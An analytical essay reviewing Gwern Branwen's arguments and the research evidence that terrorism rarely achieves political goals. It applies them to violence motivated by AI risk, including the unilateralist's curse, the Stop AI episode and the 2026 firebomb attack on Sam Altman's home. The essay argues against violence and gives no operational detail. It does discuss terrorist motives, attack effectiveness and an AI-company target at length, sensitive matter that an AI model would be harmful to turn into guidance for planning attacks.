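# Gwern's "Terrorism Is Not Effective" and the argument against violence over AI risk

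## What the two essays claim

Terrorism is violence by non-state actors, usually against civilians, meant to achieve a political result. In two essays, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* and *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern Branwen argues that it almost never achieves that result, and that most people who take part want friends, belonging and status in a group instead. In 2012 he applied the argument to people who fear that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The same reasoning became prominent again in April 2026, after a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

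Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of a writer who publishes long, heavily footnoted essays on his website. His *Changelog* covers subjects including statistics, self-experiments with sleep and drugs, darknet markets, Japanese animation and text-generating AI.

Gwern dates both essays to 2009 in his site's *‘terrorism’ tag* index. He posted the first, *Terrorism is not about Terror*, on LessWrong, a web forum for people who want to reason better, where it drew a lively and partly hostile thread. The second grew out of one of his comments there. Only an abstract and a link now remain on the forum, but he has kept adding to the versions on his site. One cites work from 2023, and the other mentions events of 2024. Much of the evidence is therefore more recent than the original argument.

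### Stated goals and actual behaviour

Gwern argues against the strategic model of terrorism. *What Terrorists Really Want* (Max Abrahms, 2008) defines this model as the view that terrorists are political utility maximisers. On this view, a person turns to terrorism when its expected political gains minus its expected costs exceed the net benefit of other forms of protest. Governments rely on the model both when they refuse all concessions and when they offer some, because they hope to change the political payoff. Gwern describes how a terrorist group would develop under the model. People with fixed political aims find that ordinary politics fails them and choose violence as the efficient next step. The frightened public presses its leaders, the leaders concede much of what the group wanted, and the group dissolves.

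Against this he sets seven observations, all from Abrahms, a political scientist:

1. Attacks on civilians do not win groups their stated political goals. In the counts Gwern cites, the success rate is below ten percent.
2. Groups do not keep violence for last, and they seldom take an opportunity to become a peaceful political party. In the paraphrase of Schneier, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*, terrorism is their first resort.
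3. They turn down compromises as a reflex, even when the government offers significant concessions, and they tend to step up attacks during peace talks. Gwern finds this strange on tactical grounds alone, since a group can pocket the gains and break the peace later.
4. Their demands drift. Disgruntled members of al-Qaeda complained that its political objectives "shift with the wind".
5. Most attacks go unclaimed. Unknown perpetrators carried out 64 percent of those recorded worldwide since 1968, and a government cannot give in to a demand that nobody has made.
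6. Groups with identical programmes routinely attack each other more than the enemy they say they share.
7. They resist disbanding, both when they keep failing and when the original grievance has gone away.

Gwern infers motive from behaviour. A group that chiefly wanted independence for a province would accept half of it if offered, claim responsibility for its attacks, ally with others who wanted the same thing, and disband once it had won. Groups with very different ideologies do little of this, so Gwern concludes that the stated goal is not what motivates their members. He borrows the form of his title from the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a series of posts on the pattern "X is not about X", arguing that an activity's advertised purpose often hides another.

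A further argument concerns money. Bin Laden boasted that the attacks of September 11, 2001 had cost al-Qaeda $500,000 and the United States more than $500 billion. Attacks with anything like that return are very rare, although terrorist groups know how cheap attacks can be. RAND researchers analysed financial records from al-Qaeda in Iraq and found that most of the money went to personnel, including the families of dead and imprisoned members.

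The step from "this does not work" to "this is not what they want" is weak, because people can also be wrong about what works. Gwern quotes Abrahms on this in a footnote. Bin Laden's statements show that he modelled the 2001 attacks on guerrilla victories in Lebanon, Afghanistan and Somalia, all won against soldiers rather than civilians. Someone who misreads history like that may want exactly what he says he wants. Error explains the first puzzle on the list well, but not the refusals to compromise or disband. *What Makes Terrorists Tick* (Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues, 2009) replies that a strategic account can explain all seven puzzles, including those refusals, once it considers the relation between a group's leaders and the people they depend on. If this is right, the puzzles count against a crude strategic model but not against a subtler one.

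### The social explanation

Gwern's own answer is that terrorism is about socialising. People join for comradeship and status, and the political programme is what the group happens to have in common. He takes most of this from Abrahms, who calls terrorists "rational people" using terrorism mainly to form strong ties with each other. Gwern says in his subtitle that they act irrationally, but he means in relation to their political goals. Their conduct makes sense if they want company. A member whose closest friends are all in the group stands to lose them if it makes peace or disbands, and an unclaimed attack still earns him credit with the people who know who did it.

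The best-known figures are about how people join. Marc Sageman studied public records on about 172 members of the global jihadist movement and found that nearly two thirds had joined with a small circle of friends or had a longtime friend already inside. (Gwern takes this from Randy Borum's 2004 review of the psychology of terrorism.) In Turkey, 1,100 interviewed terrorists were ten times more likely to say they had joined "because their friends were members" than because of ideology. Abrahms reports that members of ETA, the IRA, the Red Brigades and the Weather Underground gave the same reason.

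Sageman's number describes how people joined the movement but gives little evidence of their motives. People also join churches and political parties through friends, and we don't conclude from this that they have no convictions. The Turkish interviews are better evidence because the interviewers asked people why they joined, though people explaining their membership of an illegal group have some reason to play down their convictions.

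Gwern also tries to rule out competing explanations. Gwern rejects madness because the psychologist Ariel Merari's team interviewed the families of 32 of 34 Palestinian suicide bombers and found no suicidal symptoms or unusual isolation. Greed seems unlikely because members of al-Qaeda in Iraq were giving up at least half of their lifetime income. A LessWrong reader proposed that attacks let terrorists feel better about themselves and their humiliated people. Gwern replied that such people should have joined al-Qaeda before the September 2001 attacks, to help carry them out, but recruitment rose afterwards, when the group had more prestige to share. This is a fair objection to the self-esteem theory, but the strategic model also predicts that rise, since a group that has just shown its strength seems more likely to succeed.

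Another reader in the *Terrorism is not about Terror* thread asked why people who want company don't just go to the pub. Someone replied that terrorist groups might also offer status, money and a purpose. Gwern's essay covers this in more detail than the thread does. Sageman writes that friendships made in jihad, like those made in combat, seem more intense than others and make outside friendships feel worth less. A study of Colombian guerrillas who stayed until their groups demobilised found that they stayed for social and practical needs, for shared beliefs, and because the group made them feel important. Since those reasons include shared beliefs, the social motive was not the only one even here.

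The most memorable example is the end of Black September, a unit of Fatah, the main Palestinian faction. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman heard the story from a senior Fatah general, whom he does not name. By 1973 Fatah's leaders wanted to be rid of the unit, but they feared that its members, who were willing to go anywhere and die if asked, would not accept being disbanded. So they brought roughly a hundred young women to Beirut and introduced them to the men. They offered any member who married $3,000, a furnished flat and a nonviolent job, with another $5,000 for a baby within a year. According to the general, all the men married and settled down, and later refused to travel abroad because they feared being arrested and losing their families.

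Gwern offers this as evidence about motive, not as a policy to copy. It is still one man's recollection of his own success. The men received money, housing and work along with wives, so nobody can say which of these worked. The leaders also seem quite strategic in the story, since they shut the unit down once they judged that it was no longer useful. Gwern's own footnotes include contrary evidence from a summary of an MI5 study. Most of the British terrorists over thirty in the study had steady relationships and children, and the analysts warned against assuming that a family man is less likely to attack. Abrahms, reviewing the literature in 2010, nonetheless thought there was growing evidence that social factors tend to matter more than political ones, both in why people become terrorists and in why they stop.

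In a passage that Gwern added later, Abrahms separates outcome goals, the political changes a group demands, from process goals, such as press attention, recruits, morale and cohesion, which keep the group going. Terrorism fails to achieve outcome goals but often achieves process goals. This claim is broader than "it's about socialising", since a leader can seek attention and recruits out of pure calculation. By 2015, in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Abrahms 2015), he was using an organisational theory in which members further from the leadership have more freedom and are more inclined to attack civilians. That theory also doesn't assume that terrorism wins concessions, but it explains attacks on civilians mainly by leaders' weak control over members, and much less by friendship.

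### Poor methods as evidence of motive

*Terrorism Is Not Effective* argues mainly that terrorists are bad at killing people. Gwern discusses their political failure, the subject the title suggests, only in passing.

Gwern presents evidence that terrorists usually kill few people and often bungle their attacks. In a database of more than 19,900 attacks between 1968 and 2004, only about 35 percent killed or injured anybody. The attacks of September 2001, by far the deadliest, killed as many people as American road accidents do in 29 days, and bin Laden's recorded remarks suggest that he had expected far fewer deaths. Gwern then compares organised groups with individuals who committed mass murder without an organisation. Several of these individuals killed more people than well-funded terrorists usually do, and most had prepared very little, whereas groups favour elaborate schemes that often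 fail.

"Terrorism Is Not Effective" argues that doing harm cannot be terrorists' main goal. If it were, they would choose the methods that do the most harm for the effort. Some of their own propagandists have urged followers to carry out simpler attacks, so the groups know that better methods are available, yet hardly any of them switch.

Gwern's subtitle allows a second explanation, that terrorists are stupid. He dismisses it because stupidity might explain one group's failure but not the failure of all groups for centuries, which he thinks needs a more general cause. This dismissal is too quick, because a movement that recruits in secret, under police pressure and from a tiny pool of volunteers will be short of competent people in any country and any decade. The essay's many anecdotes of incompetence fit this explanation at least as well as they fit his, since a plotter who bungles an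 attack may still have wanted very much to succeed.

He gives more room to a rival explanation from the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt, who argues in *Terror and Consent* that terrorists want propaganda, so a spectacular attack serves them better than an efficient one and the number of dead is secondary. When a LessWrong reader raised this, Gwern answered with the fifth puzzle, arguing that an attack nobody claims doesn't promote any particular cause. The reader then listed famous attacks that had a clear political purpose. Gwern replied that unclaimed attacks outnumber claimed ones by about two to one, and that the claimed ones just come to mind more easily (the availability heuristic).

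In the essay he adds that spectacle is not the best way to frighten people. He imagines an unspectacular campaign and argues that it would terrify the public more. As a real example, he cites the anonymous letter attacks of autumn 2001, which killed five people and, as he remembers it, at least doubled the terror that followed September 11.

That last claim rests on one person's memory, and it is about fear, while Bobbitt's point is about publicity. An anonymous campaign may frighten people, but it doesn't draw attention to a cause. Gwern's reply is strongest for the majority of attacks, which no one claims. Bobbitt's explanation still holds for the famous minority, and it is consistent with the process goals that Gwern later adopted from Abrahms.

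The social explanation also accounts for the particular way in which terrorists are inefficient. Friends discuss elaborate attacks because those are more interesting to talk about. An effective plan could mean years of dull training, military discipline and permanent separation from one another, which Gwern writes would "spoil the fun."

### The absence of true fanatics

In an appendix, Gwern extends the argument beyond terrorists. He uses an invented scenario, which he calls absurd, to argue that a few completely dedicated people of ordinary ability could do enormous damage to almost any institution. Such damage is rare because, although plenty of people profess to hate some company or government, almost none will give up comfort, family and life itself to destroy it. The few who might would still have to find each other and act together, and coordination is hard for any group whose members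 want different things. He concludes that people could do far more than they ever will. On this account, terrorism is ineffective because of the people who take it up, not because of violence as such. At the end he wonders whether this must always be so, or whether drugs, electrical brain stimulation or edited copies of human minds might one day produce the missing fanatics.

### How the essays lean on each other

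Each essay fills a gap in the other. If Gwern had written only the first, a defender of the strategic model could say that terrorists sincerely want political change and are doing what they can with poor means. He answers in the second essay that better means were available, and the first refers readers there. The second essay alone would establish at most that killing is not the main aim, which leaves politics, publicity and many other explanations possible. For the claim that terrorists seek friendship and status, he refers back to the first. Together, the essays argue by elimination that terrorists are motivated by companionship, since neither their stated politics nor a desire to kill explains what they do. That argument depends on considering every plausible explanation, and honest error and the survival of the organisation should both be among them.

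Nearly all the political evidence, including the success rates and the studies of backlash (the hardening of a public or government against a cause because of violence done in its name), is in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*. The only substantial political evidence in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* is a long excerpt from Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which came out in 2011, two years after the essay. Pinker's figures on political success come from Abrahms and Audrey Cronin, whose work Gwern also uses in the first essay.

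## How strong the evidence is that terrorism fails

Gwern calls it "incontrovertible" on statistical grounds that terrorism is a shockingly ineffective strategy. He relies mostly on one passage in a 2012 paper by Abrahms, which summarises several datasets in a line or two each. The original studies support a low success rate, but they are much less clear about why the rate is low or whether the same groups would have done better by other means.

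### Three successes out of 42

Abrahms (2006) wrote *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* because he thought claims of success rested on a few famous victories. To avoid choosing cases by their outcome, he studied all 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. He identified 42 policy objectives from their stated aims and graded each as a total, partial or limited success, or as no success. He found three successes, or 7 percent. Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces out in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of northern and eastern Sri Lanka from 1990, which he graded as a partial success.

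Most of Abrahms's rules favour the groups. He credits terrorism with every success, whatever else contributed, and deducts nothing when an attack provokes a response that sets the cause back. One rule works against them, because he says a limited success is neither a success nor a failure but keeps the four limited successes in the total of 42, where they lower the success rate as failures do. Counting them as successes would raise the rate to 17 percent.

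The passage Gwern quotes from Abrahms's 2008 paper gives 0 percent for what looks like the same sample. The difference comes from a split in the 2006 study between groups that mainly attacked civilians and groups that mainly attacked military or diplomatic targets. The nine groups in the second category had 14 of the objectives and all three successes. The other 19 groups achieved none of their 28 objectives. So the 7 percent rate covers every group on an official list of terrorists, while the 0 percent rate covers only those that mainly attacked civilians, which is what most people mean by terrorism.

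The quoted passage also describes the sample as 28 campaigns, although the percentages are shares of objectives. The 7 percent figure is the same either way, since two of the 28 groups achieved something. The zero success rate for groups that mainly attacked civilians is less secure, because three of the four limited successes belong to them. Counting limited successes would give these groups 3 of 28 objectives, against 4 of 14 for the others.

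Abrahms explains the split by what the target country infers about the attackers' goals. openDemocracy's *Insurgency vs terrorism*, an article based on his study, gives the example of al-Qaeda, which said it wanted the United States out of the Persian Gulf and an end to American ties with Israel and moderate Muslim governments. Most Americans concluded that it wanted to kill them and destroy their way of life, goals nobody would bargain over. An attack on soldiers looks more like a protest against a policy, which a government can change.

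The 2006 numbers are weak support for this claim, though it may well be right. Two organisations account for all three successes. If two groups were drawn at random from the 28, there would be about a one in ten chance that both were among the nine that mainly attacked military targets. All three successes also concerned territory, while no group that wanted to transform or destroy a state succeeded. Among the eight territorial objectives, groups that mainly attacked military targets achieved three out of five, and the others achieved none out of three. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the target from the effect of the demand. One of the successes also did not last, because the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

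### Three rates from the same 27 victories

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, used a far larger sample of 648 groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. For each group that had ended, they recorded one main cause: policing, military force, a move into politics, splintering, or victory, meaning that the group achieved its goals. They found 27 victories. Gwern, quoting Abrahms, gives the success rate as 4 percent, while RAND, which published the study, gives it as 10 percent. Both figures are correct, because the first is a share of all 648 groups and the second is a share of a smaller total.

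| Victories as a share of | Number of groups | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| all groups | 648 | 4.2% |
| groups that had ended in any way | 404 | 6.7% |
| groups that had ended without splintering | 268 | 10.1% |

In 2006, 244 groups were still active. The 4 percent figure counts all of them as failures, including any that had only just started. Another 136 had splintered, with members carrying on in other groups. The 10 percent figure leaves those out, which makes it slightly too high, since a group that falls apart before winning anything has not succeeded.

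The count of victories is also an imperfect measure of how often terrorism works. Jones and Libicki say that in most of these cases terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome. Several groups that wanted an independent Armenia disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed, though they had played no part in the collapse. On the other hand, 114 groups ended by moving into politics, and some of these won real concessions in the process. The M-19 guerrillas in Colombia negotiated a settlement, joined the talks on a new constitution and got a role in forming a political party. Jones and Libicki class that as politics, so it doesn't raise the success rate. But the same category includes groups that only gave up violence, so not all 114 can be counted as victories.

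Group size mattered more than any other factor measured. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Nearly two thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, so the overall success rate largely reflects very small organisations.

Audrey Cronin reached a similar conclusion in *How Terrorism Ends* (2009). According to Steven Pinker's summary, she looked at 457 campaigns since 1968 and found that 94 percent achieved none of their strategic aims. Abrahms, in the passage Gwern quotes, says under 5 percent prevailed and describes her work as a re-examination of the groups in the Jones and Libicki study. Her result is therefore a useful check on how Jones and Libicki coded their cases, but it adds little independent evidence.

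### Compared with what?

A success rate of 4 or 7 percent is hard to judge without a comparison. Abrahms compares it with economic sanctions, which by one estimate work 34 percent of the time. This is a poor comparison because sanctions are imposed by states, which seldom demand anything like the objectives on his list, such as a utopian society in Japan or the destruction of Israel. A small movement with such a goal would almost certainly fail whatever tactics it used.

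Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all seeking large changes such as the fall of a regime, the end of an occupation or secession. In their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, they count a campaign as successful if it achieved its full stated goal within a year of its peak and contributed to the result. By this standard, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

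Gwern uses this study, again through Abrahms, as evidence that violence hurts a group in bargaining. But the violent campaigns include guerrilla wars against soldiers, as Abrahms points out, so 26 percent is not a success rate for terrorism. That figure is also more than twice the highest of the three rates in the table above. The nonviolent figure leaves out the many protests that never attract more than a few dozen people, because the dataset includes a protest only once it has become a sizeable campaign. Someone choosing between terrorism and a very small peaceful protest can't estimate the odds of either from these numbers.

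Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) has a better comparison. It covers only rebel groups in civil wars between 1989 and 2004, and compares those that carried out systematic, indiscriminate attacks on civilians with those that did not. The groups that carried out such attacks were less likely to achieve their political objectives, and their wars lasted longer. All of the groups were strong enough to fight a civil war, so extreme weakness explains much less of the gap than it could in the other datasets. This is the best evidence for Gwern's claim that terrorism fails politically. The longer wars suggest that attacks on civilians may still help a rebel group survive, which Abrahms would call a process goal.

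### Scholars who think terrorism works

The political scientist Robert Pape makes the best-known case that terrorism works, based on his study of suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. In six of his eleven campaigns, the target state made significant policy changes. Pape thinks this is remarkable for groups so much weaker than the states they fight, and he concludes that terrorists use the method because they have learned that it works. He also argues that democracies are especially likely to give in because their voters are sensitive to civilian deaths.

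Abrahms replies that ten of the eleven campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, six of them against Israel alone. He also objects that Pape counts Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent in the same period. Pape also counts the release of one Hamas leader from prison in 1997, when Israel was imprisoning or killing many other Palestinian militants. Abrahms concludes that Pape mistook occasional tactical gains for strategic success.

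The criticism of Pape's sample is hard to answer, but the other criticisms are largely a disagreement about what counts as success. Pape himself says that suicide terrorism is unlikely to win ambitious goals, and a group that extracts a partial withdrawal has changed a government's policy even if it wanted the whole territory. Abrahms also says that guerrilla groups won all the victories in Pape's sample. That is hard to reconcile with Abrahms's complaint about the Palestinian cases, since his own study classes Hamas as a group that mainly attacks civilians.

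Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, studied what rebels gain before any victory. She followed 106 African rebel groups, 45 of which had used terrorism, month by month from 1989 to 2010, and recorded whether the government held formal talks with them and what it conceded. Talks matter to rebels because they bring recognition and because governments concede little without them; 64 percent of concessions came in months with negotiations. Each additional attack in one month raised the odds of talks in the next by about 16 percent. The predicted chance of talks rose from around 30 percent with no attacks to about 88 percent with 20. She reports that groups also won more concessions when they attacked more, even counting only those that met a demand fully or substantially.

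The 88 percent figure applies to a month with far more attacks than usual. The average was 0.36 attacks a month, and at that level the model's predicted chance of talks rises by only about one percentage point. The database Thomas uses also includes attacks on government officials and property, which were among the most frequent targets, and Abrahms would not count many of these as attacks on civilians. Thomas controls for each rebel group's general strength, but a group having a good month might both attack more and look more worth talking to.

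Thomas and Fortna could both be right. Rebels who attack civilians could get more meetings and concessions during a war, fight for longer, and still end up with less of what they wanted. But if Thomas is right, terrorism can win some concessions from governments.

### What attacks did to Israeli opinion

Gwern writes that terrorism "reliably" produces a backlash towards conservatism and strengthens hardliners. Israel is a good place to check this, because it has suffered many attacks and has surveyed its voters before every election since 1969. Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, used the surveys from six elections between 1988 and 2006. They asked whether Jewish Israelis living near attacks became more or less willing to give up territory for peace. They left out residents of the West Bank and Gaza, and measured terrorism by deaths per head in each of 18 subdistricts, usually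 over the year before the election. In simplified form, their model is:

willingness to concede = *a* × deaths + *b* × deaths² + effects of place, year and personal background

The estimates have *a* positive and *b* negative, so willingness to concede rises with the first deaths, peaks when deaths reach −*a*/2*b*, and falls below its starting point only above twice that level. The data contain 102 combinations of subdistrict and year. Further deaths would have hardened opinion in seven of them, but the total effect was negative in only one, Jerusalem in 2003. By this estimate, attacks had made local people more willing to give up land in almost all the others.

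Gould and Klor checked for other explanations of their result. They found no sign that people moved away from dangerous areas, or that local opinion at one election predicted attacks before the next. But when they drop the squared term and fit a straight line, they find no effect.

A larger problem is that the model compares places with each other, and its year effects remove anything that changed opinion across the whole country at once. Suppose an attack makes all Israelis less willing to concede, but has a slightly smaller effect on people who live nearby. The model would show this as a softening. The study is therefore good evidence that people near attacks reacted differently from people further away, but weaker evidence for the authors' conclusion that terrorism moved the entire political landscape to the left.

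Even so, Gwern's "reliably" is too strong. Attacks pushed voters towards right-wing parties, as an earlier study by Claude Berrebi and Klor had found, but Gould and Klor found that those parties were themselves becoming more willing to give up territory. So although the shift in votes looks like the backlash Gwern describes, a vote for the right meant something different in 2006 than in 1988. In the published abstract of *Does terrorism work?*, Gould and Klor note that they did not assess whether terrorism worked better than nonviolent means.

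### Weak groups and small gains

Terrorism may look ineffective partly because groups that are losing choose it. *Twisting Arms and Sending Messages*, a study of terrorist tactics in civil wars, describes terrorism as a way for rebels to put pressure on a government when they are much weaker than it is. Weak rebels would lose more often than strong ones with any tactic, so a simple comparison of tactics makes terrorism look less effective than it is.

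Abrahms replies in a footnote to the 2006 paper that if terrorists fail because they are weak, forcing a policy change is still a long shot for them. That is a reason to doubt that a small group will win, but it does little to show that terrorism lowers its chances. He cites better evidence on that point in the 2012 passage, from Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler's study of hostage-taking. They found that governments were more likely to comply when the hostage-takers refrained from bloodshed, even after allowing for tactical differences. All of these groups took hostages, so the choice of terrorism can't explain the difference, although the more violent ones may have differed in other ways.

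The other dispute is about goals that counts of policy victories leave out. Chenoweth and colleagues raised one of these in their reply to Abrahms, leaders' need to keep their supporters. A leader who keeps his followers, or wrecks a peace deal that would have left him with nothing, has got something he wanted. Abrahms had granted part of this in 2006, when he wrote that there was little debate about terrorism's ability to win attention and support. His example was Yasser Arafat's invitation to address the United Nations 18 months after the attack on the 1972 Olympics.

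### Evidence since 2020

More recent work has made the selection problem clearer. In *The Power to Resist* (2020), Polo and González treat terrorism in civil wars as a way to mobilise supporters, for example by provoking the government into indiscriminate repression. They find that battlefield losses influence when rebels use terrorism, because a losing group has more need to rally civilians. Some of the link between terrorism and defeat must therefore exist because losing leads groups to use terrorism. Polo and González also criticise many earlier studies for playing down the risk of alienating the civilians on whom most rebels depend, so their own account still allows for terrorism to backfire.

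The comparison with peaceful protest has changed more. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 53 percent in the older dataset. Quoting the older figure now overstates how often peaceful protest succeeds. However, only 8 percent of violent campaigns had succeeded, so the nonviolent advantage had grown from about two to one to about four to one.

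Any updated count should also include two recent victories. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation, led the offensive that took Damascus in December 2024. Both had attacked civilians, but they won as large armed forces that captured and held territory. Jones and Libicki had found in 2008 that the biggest groups were most likely to win.

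## How the argument has been used against violence over AI risk

The most recent winners were large armed forces, and people who fear AI have no such forces. In March 2012, Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that these people could not get their way by force. The essay is about Moore's law, the long trend of computer chips becoming faster and cheaper. Some people worried that whole brain emulations, which are detailed copies of human brains running on computers, might be dangerous. Emulations would need enormous computing power, so slower progress in chips would delay them and make it more likely that programmers wrote an AI from scratch first.

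Gwern argues that governments could bring about this delay by regulating the few companies that make advanced chips and backing the rules with military force, but that terrorists could not. He does not argue that anyone should want the delay. He writes that slower economic growth leads to deaths, and that the case for the delay would have to be far more solid than any he could make.

### Four reasons terrorists would fail

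A company that has spent billions on a factory can easily afford to defend it. Gwern thinks ordinary security would stop any terrorist group in the countries concerned, and that a first successful attack would lead other companies to protect themselves better. He concedes that new weapons could change this, but suspects they will help defenders at least as much as attackers.

Gwern had argued in earlier essays that terrorist groups are dysfunctional and rarely win, and he expected a group worried about AI to do even worse. Educated people still disagreed about whether anyone could build AI this century, so he thought hardly anybody would change their mind until a harmful AI existed. The few who already cared were "geeks", whom he called famously bad at coordinating. He compared them with radical environmentalists, who could point to well-documented environmental damage and had a sympathetic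 culture behind them, but still managed nothing beyond petty arson and vandalism.

His forecast about opinion was wrong. Hundreds of computer scientists and other prominent people, including Nobel laureates, have since signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Concern about AI now looks more like environmentalism than it did in 2012. This weakens his claim that the cause was too obscure to attract anyone, but it doesn't weaken the comparison, because the environmentalists who turned to violence also failed.

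Gwern also pointed to what states did to al-Qaeda. By the end, bin Laden was hiding in Pakistan and constantly emailing his remaining subordinates. Groups like his survive mainly as local franchises sustained by national grievances, so Gwern expected any campaign against the chip industry to stay within one region. Any delay to chip production would be temporary, because manufacturers would rebuild elsewhere and expand their remaining factories.

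His last reason is that the cause has nothing to offer recruits. Communists could promise their followers high positions after the revolution, but success here would only keep chips from getting faster. No soldier, he writes, jumps on a grenade for a cost-benefit equation. This reason fits badly with his own social explanation. If people join terrorist groups for friendship and status, a group devoted to slowing down computers could provide both, whether or not it succeeded. The argument is stronger against the strategic model, in which people expect to gain something from victory.

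### The unilateralist's curse

Gwern also warns that if people use violence only as a last resort, those who act will be the ones who think the threat most pressing, and they will generally have made the largest errors in reasoning. (His earlier essays say that terrorists seldom save violence for last, but the warning does not depend on this.) He compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Philosophers have formalised the idea as the unilateralist's curse, which applies when many people can each take the same action alone.

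Suppose an act would do harm, and each of 1,000 people has a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. On average, ten of them will make that mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent.

| People who could act alone | Chance that at least one wrongly decides to act |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

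Even if better judgement cut each person's chance of error to 0.1 percent, a group of 1,000 would still have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one person who gets it wrong. Getting that below 1 percent would require each person to be wrong only about once in 100,000 such decisions. The chance also rises as a movement grows, so the spread of concern about AI since 2012 has increased it.

The practical advice is to treat other people's restraint as evidence. Someone who learns that he is the only one of 1,000 equally informed people who thinks an attack would help has good reason to suspect that he is wrong. But the calculation assumes that people make errors independently, and members of a movement read the same arguments. Shared errors make it less likely that one person goes wrong alone but more likely that many go wrong together, in which case the opinions of friends provide no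 warning. People can use the unilateralist's curse to judge how far to distrust a conclusion that few others share, but it doesn't show that an act is harmful, so the case that violence would fail has to come from other evidence.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Some readers thought Gwern favoured terrorism. Gwern first posted the essay on LessWrong with a question about how to stop Moore's law as its title. In the summary, Gwern wrote that attacks could delay brain emulation, but did not make clear that only a state could carry them out.

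One reader asked whether Gwern was suggesting that people attack factories. Gwern answered "Maybe" and asked what the reader's own expected value calculations came to. Another reader quoted a line about sabotage and asked whether that would be illegal. Gwern replied that it depended on whether the people doing it were also making the laws. This makes sense if he meant governments, as he did in the essay, but nobody who had read only the summary could tell. A third reader wrote that he could not imagine doing some calculations, checking them a few times and then killing people over the result.

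A member called rwallace reportedly left the site because of the essay. Months later a commenter called Epiphany told Gwern that the post was "haunting the site" because people saw the summary, assumed that the attackers would be terrorists, and stopped before reaching the conclusion that only a conventional military could succeed. Epiphany asked him to change the title and to state at the beginning, with a link, that terrorism is not effective.

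Gwern changed the title, put the failure of terrorism into the summary, reworked the introduction, and deleted the copy on LessWrong so that people would read the current version. In the old text, "we" might "actively sabotage" hardware development, whereas in the current one an organisation such as a world government might withdraw subsidies, regulate or impose penalties. He was less concerned about rwallace, and said the site might be better off without such a careless reader.

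Gwern attributed the misunderstanding to his own research. He had read about terrorism for scores of hours, and it seemed to him "such an obviously useless approach" that he didn't need to say anything about it. Most of his readers had not done that reading, and a writer whose stated objection to violence is that it fails will look like a supporter to anyone who doesn't already know that it fails.

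Gwern's own essay is still the clearest example of applying his work on terrorism to AI. Most later arguments against violence over AI risk reach his conclusion through different reasoning and do not cite him.

### Stop AI and the attack on Altman's home

The question stayed largely hypothetical until November 2025, when Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of its leaders, in a dispute over access to the group's money. Stop AI wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. It had an explicit policy of nonviolence, and its members liked to cite Chenoweth and Stephan's book on civil resistance. Fortune (2026) reported that Kirchner had suggested abandoning nonviolence. According to Futurism, he told Hall that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

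Kirchner then disappeared. Police circulated an internal alert describing him as armed and dangerous and a possible threat to OpenAI's employees, and the company locked down its San Francisco offices. Members of Stop AI said they did not think he was a danger to the public and were more worried about his health. In April 2026, with Kirchner still missing, Stop AI announced that it had removed him from the group.

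Kirchner lost his place in the group, whereas Gwern describes members of terrorist organisations gaining standing through violence. But the episode also suggests that arguments about effectiveness have limits. Kirchner had helped to found a group that quoted the best-known study in favour of nonviolence, and he reportedly gave up on nonviolence anyway.

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting an exterior gate on fire but injuring nobody. Local prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, among other offences, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). A criminal complaint from the US Department of Justice (2026) added two federal charges, attempted destruction of property by means of explosives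 and possession of an unregistered firearm. Newsday (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5.

Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama had written about opposing AI companies and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. His public defender says that he was in acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. In June, police were still investigating whether he had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

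On July 8, the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that Moreno-Gama's diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. The defence was not seeking diversion at that stage.

If Moreno-Gama carried out the attack and acted alone, it is little evidence for or against Gwern's social explanation, which is about groups. The unilateralist's curse fits a lone attacker better, but it describes people who weigh up an act and misjudge it. If the defence is right about his psychosis, he may not have weighed up the attack at all.

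### Three statements against violence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, responded to the attack with a long essay on LessWrong. He begins by distinguishing lawful state force from violence by individuals. In a well-run state, official violence is predictable and avoidable because it comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn, whereas nobody can learn the rules of everyone who might throw a firebomb. Yudkowsky wants lawful force. His organisation has drafted a treaty that would keep the specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. If a country defied the restrictions and diplomacy failed, other states would enforce them by military means.

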